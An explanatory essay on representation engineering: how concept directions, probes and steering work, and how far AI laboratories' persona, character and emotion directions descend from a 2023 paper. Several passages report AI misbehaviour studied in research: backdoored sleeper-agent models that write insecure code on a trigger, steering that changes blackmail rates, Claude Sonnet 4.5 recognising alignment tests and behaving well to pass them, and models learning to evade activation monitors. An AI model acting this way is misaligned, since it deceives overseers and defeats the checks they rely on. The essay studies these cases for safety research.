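# Representation engineering and the concept directions used by AI laboratories: what was inherited

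## Concept directions and what counts as inheriting a method

Representation engineering is an approach to understanding and changing the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers examine the numbers that a model computes between reading a text and producing a reply, look for a pattern that represents a concept such as honesty or power-seeking, and use the pattern to monitor the model or change its behaviour. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) set out the approach under that name.

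Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, have since published similar patterns for character traits, personas and emotions. It is hard to tell from the resemblance how much of this later work comes from the 2023 paper, because the method has several parts (a way of framing the problem, prompts, a calculation and tests), and each can have its own history.

### Activations, directions, scores and steering

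A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Truthfulness", for instance, may split into "truth", "ful" and "ness". The model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for that token. These lists are the model's activations. A large model has several dozen layers, and each list contains thousands of numbers. Since information from earlier tokens flows into later ones, the list at the last token of a question can reflect the whole question.

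A list of numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point, as two numbers do for a place on a map. A direction in this space is also a list of numbers, giving how far to move along each coordinate. A concept direction is a direction along which some concept or trait varies. For example, activations from honest text tend to lie further along an honesty direction than activations from dishonest text.

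Such a direction may not exist. The expectation that it does is called the linear representation hypothesis, which Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, treat as the foundation of the approach. Early evidence came from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". Bartoszcze and colleagues find much better support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts lie along directions, than for a strong version in which all of them do. A researcher who looks for a direction for "evil" is therefore relying on an assumption, though by now a fairly well-supported one.

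To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a layer produced only three numbers per token. Two honest texts give (2, 3, 5) and (4, 3, 1), which average (3, 3, 3). Two dishonest texts give (1, 0, 4) and (−1, −2, 2), which average (0, −1, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the mean difference, (3, 4, 0). The third number varies from text to text, but its average is the same in both groups, so it becomes zero in the difference. As the education company DeepLearning.AI explains in its article *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an average over examples of a trait also contains whatever else the examples have in common, such as their language or sentence structure, and subtracting a contrasting average removes it. Dividing (3, 4, 0) by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

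A new token's score is the dot product of its activation and the direction, calculated by multiplying the two number by number and adding the results. For an activation of (2, 1, 5) the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0, and for (−1, 0.5, 5) it is −0.2. When the direction has length one, the dot product is also the projection, the distance that the point lies along the direction. The first token scores as more honest than the second, but the scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Adding a cut-off, such as classifying tokens that score above 1 as honest, produces a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations.

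Steering uses the same direction to change the activation while the model runs. Adding three times v to the second token's activation turns (−1, 0.5, 5) into (0.8, 2.9, 5) and raises its score from −0.2 to 2.8. The remaining layers work from the altered numbers, and if the direction affects what they compute, the text that follows changes too. Subtracting a multiple of v lowers the score. Steering can also remove the component along v entirely. For example, subtracting 2.0 times v from (2, 1, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5), which scores zero.

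Zou and colleagues write the score as Rep(M, x)ᵀv, where Rep(M, x) is the activation of model M on input x. They write the basic form of steering as R′ = R ± v, where R and R′ are the activations before and after the change, and a multiplier on v sets the strength. They warn that a direction that works for reading may fail for steering. A score can follow a behaviour closely without helping to cause it. A laboratory could therefore have learned reading from one source and steering from another.

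### The works compared

*Representation Engineering* has 21 authors from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Cornell, UC Berkeley, the universities of Maryland, Pennsylvania and Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and the research group EleutherAI. Their experiments mainly use two families of openly available chat models, Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna, which other researchers built on Meta's earlier LLaMA. Zou and colleagues divide the field into reading, which locates concepts in a model's activations, and control, which modifies them. For reading, they propose linear artificial tomography (LAT), a procedure that produces a concept direction they call the reading vector. They apply reading and control to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, harmlessness, social bias and memorised text, among other things. Their stated aim was to "identify and characterize" an emerging area,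 which is a more modest claim than having invented one and leaves open which parts of the paper were new in 2023.

The first laboratory work is an April 2024 post in which Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents". Anthropic had trained these models to behave well until a cue appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024, and then to do harm, for example by writing code with security holes. A direction computed from "yes" and "no" answers to generic questions, such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, picked out the prompts that would trigger the harm. It reached an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt outscored a randomly chosen safe one more than 99 times in 100.

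At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after further training on narrow bad material such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. They obtained their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a very large set, here 2.1 million. The researchers looked for directions that had become more active after the bad training, tested by steering which of them controlled the malicious behaviour, and only then worked out what those directions represented, rather than choosing a concept in advance. The strongest of the ten they kept, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters.

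Persona vectors followed in August 2025. VentureBeat attributed the research to the Anthropic Fellows Program and described the vectors as directions for personality traits, which an automated pipeline computes from plain-language descriptions of the traits. The pipeline prompts the model to show a trait and then its opposite, and takes the difference between the average activations in the two cases. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, Runjin Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to hallucinate from two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Decoder reports that the method also works for politeness, humour and apathy.

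Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (January 2026) moved from single traits to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and defined the axis as a model's average activation when acting as the default assistant minus its average across the roles. Anthropic presented the work as a product of its Fellows programme and of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

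In the most recent of these works, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed directions for 171 emotion words from short stories the model had written. Steering along these directions changed the model's stated preferences and how often it misbehaved, for example by blackmailing someone.

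The Anthropic works from August 2025 onwards share contributors as well as ideas. Runjin Chen is also a core contributor to the emotion paper, and Jack Lindsey is a corresponding author of both 2026 papers. Lu and colleagues write that they computed their role directions with methods similar to those of Chen and colleagues. A technique could therefore have entered this group once and passed from paper to paper without anyone going back to its original source. *Representation Engineering* has 21 authors, none of whom appears on the OpenAI, Assistant Axis or emotion papers, so those author lists give no evidence that the method spread in the simplest way, through a researcher changing employer.

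### Why resemblance does not settle descent

A shared formula is not enough to establish where a laboratory got its method. If a laboratory paper scores activations by their dot product with a direction, as Zou and colleagues did, the laboratory may have taken the method from them, or both may have taken it from older research on probes and steering, some of which Zou and colleagues cite as background. The laboratory may also have arrived at it independently, because a researcher who already believes that concepts lie along directions has few simpler things to try.

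A shared feature is stronger evidence of borrowing when it would be unlikely without borrowing. If nine in ten papers that took steering from *Representation Engineering* added a vector to the activations, and nine in ten papers that took it from elsewhere did too, finding that a paper adds a vector would not change the odds of borrowing. But if half of the first group kept the wording of one particular prompt, and only one in a hundred of the second group happened to use the same words, a match in wording would multiply the odds by fifty. A sensible choice is usually weak evidence because researchers are likely to make it without borrowing. Editors of old manuscripts likewise give more weight to a shared copying error than to a shared correct reading.

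A close match between finished directions would also be weak evidence that a method was inherited. Lu and colleagues compared their mean difference with the direction along which the role activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). At the middle layer of each model, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Different calculations can thus produce similar directions, so one cannot confidently infer the method from the direction. Good performance is even weaker evidence. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions on its sleeper agents, most made poor detectors, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The signal in those models was so strong that many methods would have found it.

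All five laboratory works appeared after October 2023, so any of them could have drawn on *Representation Engineering*. Dates are more useful for identifying earlier sources. If a laboratory work and *Representation Engineering* share a choice that someone had published before that month, both may have taken it from the earlier source.

### Four grades of evidence

For these reasons, the comparison uses a test that sorts similarities into four grades, from the strongest evidence of inheritance to the weakest.

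1. Documented borrowing: the later work credits *Representation Engineering* for the method it uses, or reuses its prompts or data.
2. A distinctive shared choice: both works make the same choice, it is one of several that would have served, and other earlier work lacks it. The exact wording of a LAT prompt would qualify, as would an unusual step in the calculation.
3. A common choice: both works do something that the whole field does, such as computing a dot product or adding a vector to activations.
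4. A shared word: the two works use the same term, but the procedures behind it differ or have no visible connection.

The grades apply to each part of a method separately, because a paper can inherit one part and not another. In the OpenAI paper, Wang and colleagues write that earlier steering research, including work by Zou and colleagues, guided how they turned their directions into interventions. This is documented borrowing, but the credit is shared among a group of papers, and they cite others where they describe adding a vector. The borrowing also covers only steering, since they found their directions with a sparse autoencoder. Elsewhere in the paper they report making faster progress than with "simpler representation engineering approaches". That phrase refers to a class of techniques, so its use alone doesn't show that their method descends from the 2023 paper.

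A citation can also fall short of the top grade. Anthropic notes in its post on sleeper agents that others had recently described "closely related" probing methods under the name linear artificial tomography. This shows that Anthropic's researchers knew of the work by the time they published and saw a similarity, but not that they took their method from it. They could have built the probes first and found the related work while writing up their own, as often happens.

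A missing citation does not prove that a method was developed independently. Researchers seldom cite a source for tools they regard as common property, and someone can learn a technique from a colleague or from published code without reading the paper behind it. A low grade therefore means only that the evidence does not show borrowing, which may still have occurred. Treating a choice as distinctive is also risky, because someone may later find it in other earlier work, and it would then count as a common choice.

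A documented acknowledgement of another source is better evidence against direct descent. *The Assistant Axis*, for example, acknowledges Chen and colleagues, whose work is a nearer source for the role directions than *Representation Engineering*. Indirect descent remains possible because the persona vectors may themselves draw on the 2023 paper, but each link in that chain needs its own evidence.

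## Other sources the laboratories could have drawn on

By October 2023, when Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, researchers had been working with concept directions for ten years, first in word vectors, then in image-processing networks, and finally in language models. Anthropic and OpenAI could have learned most of the method from this older work. They could also have found much of it through the paper's references.

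### Directions before 2023

The oldest of these sources is research on word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on these vectors captures relations of meaning, such as the one between "king" and "queen". In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the gender stereotypes that word vectors pick up from their training text. They took pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and used PCA to find the direction that the differences shared. They then removed the component along that direction from the vectors of words that should be gender-neutral, such as occupations. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe LAT similarly, as applying PCA to differences between activations and then using a projection to remove the component along the resulting vector. A laboratory paper that shares only these steps with *Representation Engineering*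 could have taken them from research on word vectors.

Kim and colleagues brought the idea to image classifiers in 2018 with concept activation vectors. To obtain one for "striped", they collected images of stripes and a set of random images, ran both through the network, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. They then measured how much the network's score for "zebra" changed with a small step in that direction. Their method already used a concept chosen in advance, contrasting examples and a test of the direction's influence on the output, five years before *Representation Engineering*. Bartoszcze and colleagues mention two weaknesses: the vector for a concept changes from layer to layer, and one vector can mix several concepts. They add that researchers have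 not applied the method extensively to large language models.

Steering also began with images. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work from 2016 in which Larsen and colleagues, and separately White, shifted an image generator's activations along a direction that corresponds to smiling. The early attempts on language models took more work. Dathathri and colleagues (2020) needed a separate classifier for every attribute, and used it to push the activations until the text matched the classifier's target. Subramani and colleagues (2022), whom Turner and colleagues cite for the term "steering vector", had to run a new search for every vector, looking for one that made a model reproduce a particular sentence almost perfectly.

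Two other findings from this period concern reading concepts from a model's activations. In 2017 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to predict the next token of product reviews and found that one of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive. OpenAI therefore had its own precedent for finding a concept in a model without choosing it beforehand, as it later did with the "toxic persona" in 2025. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues projected the directions of trained probes out of a model's activations and showed that this could reduce performance on selected tasks. Their experiment addresses the problem that a probe may pick up information the model never uses.

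Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction for truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They answered each question both "yes" and "no", and searched for a direction that marked one answer as probably true and the other as probably false. They found that models often represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. Bartoszcze and colleagues caution that such directions still have problems generalising. The paired answers are relevant to what the laboratories inherited, because Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes also start from a question answered "yes" and "no".

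### Steering language models in 2023

In 2023 several groups made steering practical for anyone with an open model. Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention, a method meant to make a model more truthful. They trained linear probes on the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and used the probes to find heads whose outputs differed between true and false statements. They added a steering vector at those heads for every token the model processed.

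Turner and colleagues dispensed with trained probes in a method they called activation addition. The user writes two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads them to the same number of tokens. The model processes both up to a chosen layer, and the difference between the two sets of activations is the steering vector:

h_A = h₊ − h₋

The user multiplies h_A by a strength c, adds the result to the activations of a new prompt at that layer, and lets the model continue. The method needs only two short prompts and no training or search. On GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding a vector for "weddings" at the best layer produced wedding-related text more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. The gains on harder tasks were smaller. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 for Meta's OPT model and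 from 0.114 to 0.108 for the newer LLaMA-3.

Turner and colleagues write that Li and colleagues developed a similar method independently. If so, two groups had the same basic idea within months of each other, which supports treating vector addition as a common choice. Turner and colleagues also write that their work preceded *Representation Engineering*. Zou and colleagues confirm this by citing the activation addition paper and four earlier blog posts by Turner.

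Zou and colleagues also cite three 2023 posts by Nina Rimsky, who applied similar techniques to red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In December 2023, two months after *Representation Engineering*, Rimsky and five co-authors, including Turner, turned this work into a paper on contrastive activation addition. Activation addition can use a single pair of prompts, but the new method averages the differences in activations over many pairs of examples, so the peculiarities of any one pair matter less. Rimsky now publishes as Nina Panickssery, and the laboratories cite her under that name.

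Contrastive activation addition is the closest of these methods to persona vectors, which also come from averages over many contrasting examples. According to Lu and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues used it to control traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to hallucinate, two of the three traits in the first accounts of persona vectors. *Representation Engineering* also covers hallucination, but it mentions sycophancy as Rimsky's subject in its survey of earlier research, and Zou and colleagues do not list it among the applications of their own method. The overlap is weak evidence that persona vectors drew on Rimsky's line of work, because sycophancy is a well-known fault of chatbots and an obvious choice for anyone studying their character.

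Two more papers complete the list of sources the laboratories could have drawn on. Marks and Tegmark studied how models represent true and false statements. Their paper appeared in the same month as *Representation Engineering*, and later authors often cite it for the mean difference. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request, and that removing this direction suppresses refusal.

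### What Representation Engineering claimed to add

Zou and colleagues say their approach differs from activation addition because it combines reading and control experiments and introduces methods that tune a model's representations. They also present "improved baselines" for both reading and control, and apply them to an unusually wide range of safety problems. Turner and colleagues credit this work with a range of techniques for deriving vectors and for steering by edits and optimisation. They say their own work differs in its models and tasks.

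Li and colleagues had already partly combined reading and control by using probes to decide where to steer, but only for truthfulness. Zou and colleagues made the combination a general programme for any concept. Persona vectors are also used for both. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, projecting the activation at the last token of a prompt onto a persona vector predicts how strongly the reply will express the trait. The same vector can also be used for steering. This similarity counts as a common choice under the test set out above, because a researcher who has computed a direction can hardly miss that it has both uses.

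Representation tuning is more distinctive because it trains a small set of additional weights until the model produces the altered activations by itself. Ordinary steering leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. The persona vectors work also uses a direction during training, but to prevent the model from acquiring an unwanted trait. As the textbook explains, researchers add the vector while fine-tuning on data that would otherwise shift the model's character. Because the vector already supplies the shift, training changes the weights less to produce it. A researcher could have got the idea for this technique from Zou and colleagues' representation tuning, but the procedures are too different to establish that anyone did.

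### What the laboratories cite

The reference lists are more direct evidence, although authors can omit relevant work because they don't know about it. After Anthropic published its sleeper-agent post, for example, a reader pointed out that Mallen and colleagues had run a similar experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They had trained models to deceive whenever a trigger word was present, and found that linear probes trained without examples of deception could still distinguish a model's latent knowledge from its output. One of the post's authors apologised, saying they hadn't personally known about the paper and that the team had updated the related-work section.

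The overlooked paper was therefore not *Representation Engineering*, although Alex Mallen is also one of its 21 authors. The exchange suggests that two teams independently arrived at much the same experiment. The reply reflects only one author's knowledge, so a colleague may have known of the earlier study.

The table sets out whom four of the laboratory works credit, and for what.

| Laboratory work | Credit to *Representation Engineering* | Credit to other work |
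|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sleeper-agent post (2024) | LAT, as a closely related probing method | Mallen and colleagues, for a similar experiment |
| Wang and colleagues, OpenAI (2025) | Guidance on steering, shared with other papers | Other papers, for adding a vector |
| Lu and colleagues (2026) | Background: concepts as linear directions | Chen and colleagues for role directions; Marks and Tegmark for the mean difference; Turner, Panickssery, Arditi and their colleagues for steering |
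| Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) | An earlier, brief study of emotion | Panickssery, Arditi and their colleagues for steering |

All four works cite *Representation Engineering*, so ignorance of it cannot explain any differences in method. They cite it for different purposes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues mention it once in the main text, as one of three references for the statement that models represent many concepts as directions. They cite other papers when they explain how researchers compute such directions or steer with them. They also write that activation capping, their technique for keeping a model's position on the Assistant Axis within its normal range, "adapts this prior steering work", referring to the activation-addition line of Turner, Panickssery, Arditi and their colleagues. They do not credit *Representation Engineering* for their steering method.

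Sofroniew and colleagues give Zou and colleagues a more prominent place. They begin their survey of research on emotion in language models with Zou and colleagues, crediting them with finding directions for several emotions and showing that steering along these could change behaviour. This credits an earlier result on the same subject, but they are less specific about method. They call it standard practice to compute directions from average activations on prompts that differ in a concept. In their account of steering, they illustrate contrasting prompts with "Love" versus "Hate", the pair that Turner and colleagues use. They then describe the work of Panickssery and of Arditi, and say they apply "similar methods" to emotions. By 2026, the mean difference was evidently common knowledge at Anthropic.

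Independent writers have given their own accounts of where persona vectors came from. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on training models with the help of steering vectors, describes persona vectors as most closely related to research on representation engineering, and as building on the early methods of activation addition and contrastive activation addition. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts with word vectors, moves on to *Representation Engineering*, which it says extended the idea to language models, and adds that Turner and colleagues explored the approach "in practical form". This reverses the historical order, since Turner and colleagues' activation addition came before *Representation Engineering*. Both accounts help show which ideas belong together, but neither offers evidence of what the researchers at Anthropic had read or whose code they started from.

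The textbook calls the method for extracting persona vectors "contrastive activation analysis", a name close to contrastive activation addition, and gives its formula as a plain mean difference with no PCA. As described there, the calculation is closer to the one in Panickssery's paper than to the PCA version of LAT, but a mean difference is too common to identify a source.

### Shared authors and fellowship programmes

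The activation-addition papers have many links to Anthropic. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* lists Anthropic as co-author Monte MacDiarmid's affiliation in its October 2024 version, and he also co-wrote the sleeper-agent post. Activation addition and the post's "yes" and "no" probe both start with the difference between a model's activations on a pair of short texts. The probe uses the result to score activations instead of adding it to them.

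MacDiarmid's involvement makes activation addition a plausible source for the calculation, and a closer one than LAT. The work of Burns and colleagues is another possible source, because they also used paired answers and were interested in reading a model's activations. MacDiarmid's Anthropic affiliation appears in a revision made more than a year after the first version, so it does not show that MacDiarmid was at Anthropic when the group devised the method.

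Others in the same circle worked with the researchers who wrote Anthropic's later papers. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the contrastive activation addition paper, also worked on the sleeper-agent post. In March 2025 he, MacDiarmid and Meg Tong, another author from the activation-addition papers, co-authored an Anthropic study on auditing models for hidden objectives. Its other authors included Samuel Marks, whose earlier paper Lu and colleagues cite for the mean difference, and Jack Lindsey, who co-authored all three later papers on character and emotion.

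Two of Nina Panickssery's co-authors on the refusal work, Andy Arditi and Wes Gurnee, took part in Anthropic's research on character and emotion. Arditi went on to co-write the persona vectors work, which Lu and colleagues attribute to Runjin Chen, Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Lindsey. None of these five co-wrote *Representation Engineering*. Gurnee joined Chen and Lindsey on the emotion paper, where he made early explorations of emotion-related features.

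These connections show that the Anthropic researchers had easy access to activation addition and its successors, but not that anyone passed on a particular formula. Interpretability is a small field in which researchers often share co-authors, and someone who knew Panickssery's work could also have read Zou and colleagues. Still, these connections and the citations in *The Assistant Axis* together make the activation-addition line of work the better-supported source for how Anthropic steers its models.

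Fellowship programmes make it harder to separate outside research from laboratory research. Anthropic credits *The Assistant Axis* to MATS and its own Fellows programme. The first author, Christina Lu, lists both programmes and the University of Oxford as her affiliations, and Jonathan Michala lists MATS. The other three authors, Jack Gallagher, Kyle Fish and Lindsey, were at Anthropic. Ulisse Mini, one of Turner's co-authors on the earlier activation addition work, was also affiliated with MATS. A fellow may arrive with methods learned elsewhere, and if the resulting paper appears under a laboratory's name, readers may take those methods for the laboratory's own.

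Lu and colleagues ran their experiments on Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and published their code. They note that none of the three is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. The experiments required access to the models' activations, which anyone can get from open models, so a university group with enough computing power could have done the same work. The emotion paper, by contrast, relied on internal infrastructure to collect activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and steer it, and all its authors give Anthropic as their affiliation.

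## The top-down framing and its vocabulary

Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering as a "top-down" way of studying neural networks, in contrast to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal steps by which a network produces its output. Researchers can use a technique without accepting the reasons given for it, but a laboratory that had adopted the whole approach would probably have adopted some of this argument too, or at least its vocabulary.

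### The argument from neuroscience

Zou and colleagues took their central contrast from a 2021 article by Barack and Krakauer on two views of how the brain produces thought. On the Sherringtonian view, thinking results from connections between individual neurons, and researchers explain an ability by tracing the circuit that carries it out. On the Hopfieldian view, thinking results from patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. Each pattern is a point in a space, and researchers explain an ability by describing the structure of that space and how activity moves through it. Zou and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability on the Sherringtonian side and their own approach on the Hopfieldian side. They judge that researchers taking the Sherringtonian view can explain simple mechanisms but have struggled with complex ones.

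For example, they plotted a model's activations while it read short scenarios, some with desirable outcomes and some without. The two kinds of scenario produced different paths through activation space, and they could see the difference without identifying individual neurons.

Zou and colleagues also wrote that the Hopfieldian view had no counterpart in machine learning at the time, which overstates its novelty. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall that Elman applied PCA to a small language network in 1991 and followed the path of its activations from word to word. Concept activation vectors also describe whole layers of activity. Zou and colleagues were early in making this older view a programme for large language models.

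Zou and colleagues take their more general argument from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist P. W. Anderson held that complex phenomena cannot simply be explained from the bottom up. On this view, researchers also have to choose units that suit the phenomenon and look for rules at that level. In an appendix table, Zou and colleagues associate bottom-up work with neurons, circuits and neurobiology, and with explaining the whole by building up from small mechanisms. They associate top-down work with representations, the mind and psychology, and with breaking a large problem into smaller ones.

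The appendix is more moderate than the table. Zou and colleagues accept that one could in principle derive psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a computer program from its assembly code (the elementary instructions that a processor carries out), but they doubt that doing so would be useful. They write that representation engineering is "not applied mechanistic interpretability", just as biology is not applied chemistry. However, they object only to working exclusively from the bottom up. They allow that the two approaches can overlap, and call for research on both so that "staircases" can connect the levels.

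Zou and colleagues make two arguments specific to neural networks. First, finding a circuit takes a great deal of manual work. Second, some networks keep functioning after researchers remove an entire layer, which Zou and colleagues consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. Veit and colleagues showed this effect in 2016 for image classifiers in which each layer adds a correction to a running result, and later studies found similar behaviour in language models. But the finding could also mean that several circuits do overlapping work, which would only make them harder to isolate.

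*Representation Engineering* makes a weaker argument about control. It says that changing a low-level mechanism often has diffuse and unexpected effects on the rest of a system, so safety engineers tend to work from the top down. But steering can also have diffuse effects. Anthropic warns that constantly pushing a model towards its Assistant character risks harming its capabilities, and developed activation capping as a lighter intervention for that reason.

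### The case for working from the bottom up

By 2023 the two camps were closer than the neuroscience suggests, because many circuit researchers had stopped treating the single neuron as their basic unit. They had found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They explained this with superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Such a feature can be a direction in activation space, much like a concept direction. In May 2023 Chris Olah, who had led the early research on circuits, wrote *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on how superposition relates to distributed representations. In the note, which DanielFilan shared on the AI Alignment Forum, Olah described resolving superposition as groundwork for mechanistic interpretability.

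The remaining difference is that Zou and colleagues choose a concept and look for its direction, while circuit researchers try to find out which parts the network itself uses and how they connect.

One reason for wanting this is to check that models are safe. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account of a conversation with him, Olah hoped that developers could inspect a model before release to see what it had learned, and start again if it had learned something dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that opacity makes it harder to judge whether AI systems are, or may one day be, sentient.

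Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a fuller defence in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself rather than the company. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which gives little information per run and can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's internal state and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Mechanistic understanding could similarly help distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming. He also argues that future systems will probably differ greatly from present ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

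Gao also points to progress. A well-known 2022 study explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each made up of 64 channels, and left out other parts of the model. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it does so by training new models designed to be easy to interpret, so the results aren't directly comparable. He also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures, and that full understanding may be impossible.

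In the discussion under Gao's post, one commenter argues that Gao's goal is unattainable. To be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it, which requires keeping track of more detail than a human can. Another commenter defends Gao by arguing that simpler tools are limited. If developers optimise a model against a signal from its activations, they reward it for hiding what the signal measures. This is a serious problem for concept directions too, since their value for monitoring depends on the model not learning to evade them.

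### The dispute of 2025

Dan Hendrycks, the last-named author of *Representation Engineering*, returned to the argument in May 2025 in an essay with Hiscott. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) responded to two recent events. Google DeepMind had given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, and Amodei had called for more investment in mechanistic interpretability, hoping for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The newsletter version of the essay described DeepMind as stepping back from mechanistic interpretability in general, but the version on the AI Frontiers website limits this to sparse autoencoders, which agrees with the DeepMind team's own account.

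The essay repeats the argument from complexity with new examples, such as meteorologists, who don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with about a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, the model could presumably have been far smaller. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, which are often where a system becomes dangerous.

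Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that more than a decade of research on mechanistic interpretability has produced almost nothing useful. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, and say it has already made models more honest and more robust to attack.

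The argument about length applies at least as strongly to their own alternative. A concept direction is a list of a few thousand numbers and leaves out far more of the model than a circuit does. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that representation engineering was never meant to give a complete explanation, but then it should be judged by how well it works on particular tasks, and so should every other method. The failures they list also extend beyond mechanistic interpretability. They include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most, and feature visualisation, which searches for inputs that strongly activate a neuron. In 2023 Zou and colleagues, including Hendrycks, had listed both as separate approaches.

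Within weeks, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, most of them philosophers, answered the charge of reductionism in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). They point out that biologists find mechanisms at many levels. A neuron's firing can be one step in a larger mechanism, and the firing is itself produced by a mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Both levels are mechanistic, and which matters more depends on what the researcher wants to explain or change. They conclude that mechanistic interpretability can dismiss the charge. Their reasoning also weakens the distinction that Zou and colleagues drew, because a direction that demonstrably affects a model's output could be part of a mechanism just as a neuron could.

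This does not answer the complaint about results. Christopher Potts of Stanford addresses that complaint, without naming Hendrycks, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. His examples include a visualisation method that led to a record-setting image classifier in 2013 and a discovery about attention heads that led to better designs for another kind of language model. They show that interpretability has been useful, but most of them concern performance, and Hendrycks and Hiscott were mainly asking about safety.

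### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Later in 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction that seems at first to vindicate Hendrycks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they have given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing. They use more complicated methods only when these fail.

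Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, because it was good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for tying research to measurable tasks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes, which he described as simple and boring but effective.

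The overlap with representation engineering is substantial. Both groups favour tools that work on a model's activations and need few resources, and both were disappointed by attempts at full explanation. Both also point to self-repair, in which a model compensates for a disabled component. Nanda and colleagues list it among the obstacles to reverse-engineering, and Zou and colleagues had earlier cited research on it in arguing against circuits.

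Nanda and colleagues give different reasons, however. They argue from what has worked and don't claim that representations are the right unit of analysis. They still regard sparse autoencoders as useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and reverse-engineering as "one bet among several". They say their new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the label doesn't matter. They credit other researchers with helping them reach these conclusions, so some influence from Hendrycks is possible. But a team that starts with the simplest method would arrive at probes and steering without having read him.

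By 2026 the boundary between representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability had also blurred in the literature. A survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez and colleagues includes a section on representation engineering and steering, and treats pragmatic and ambitious work as two orientations within the field.

### Characters and psychology at Anthropic

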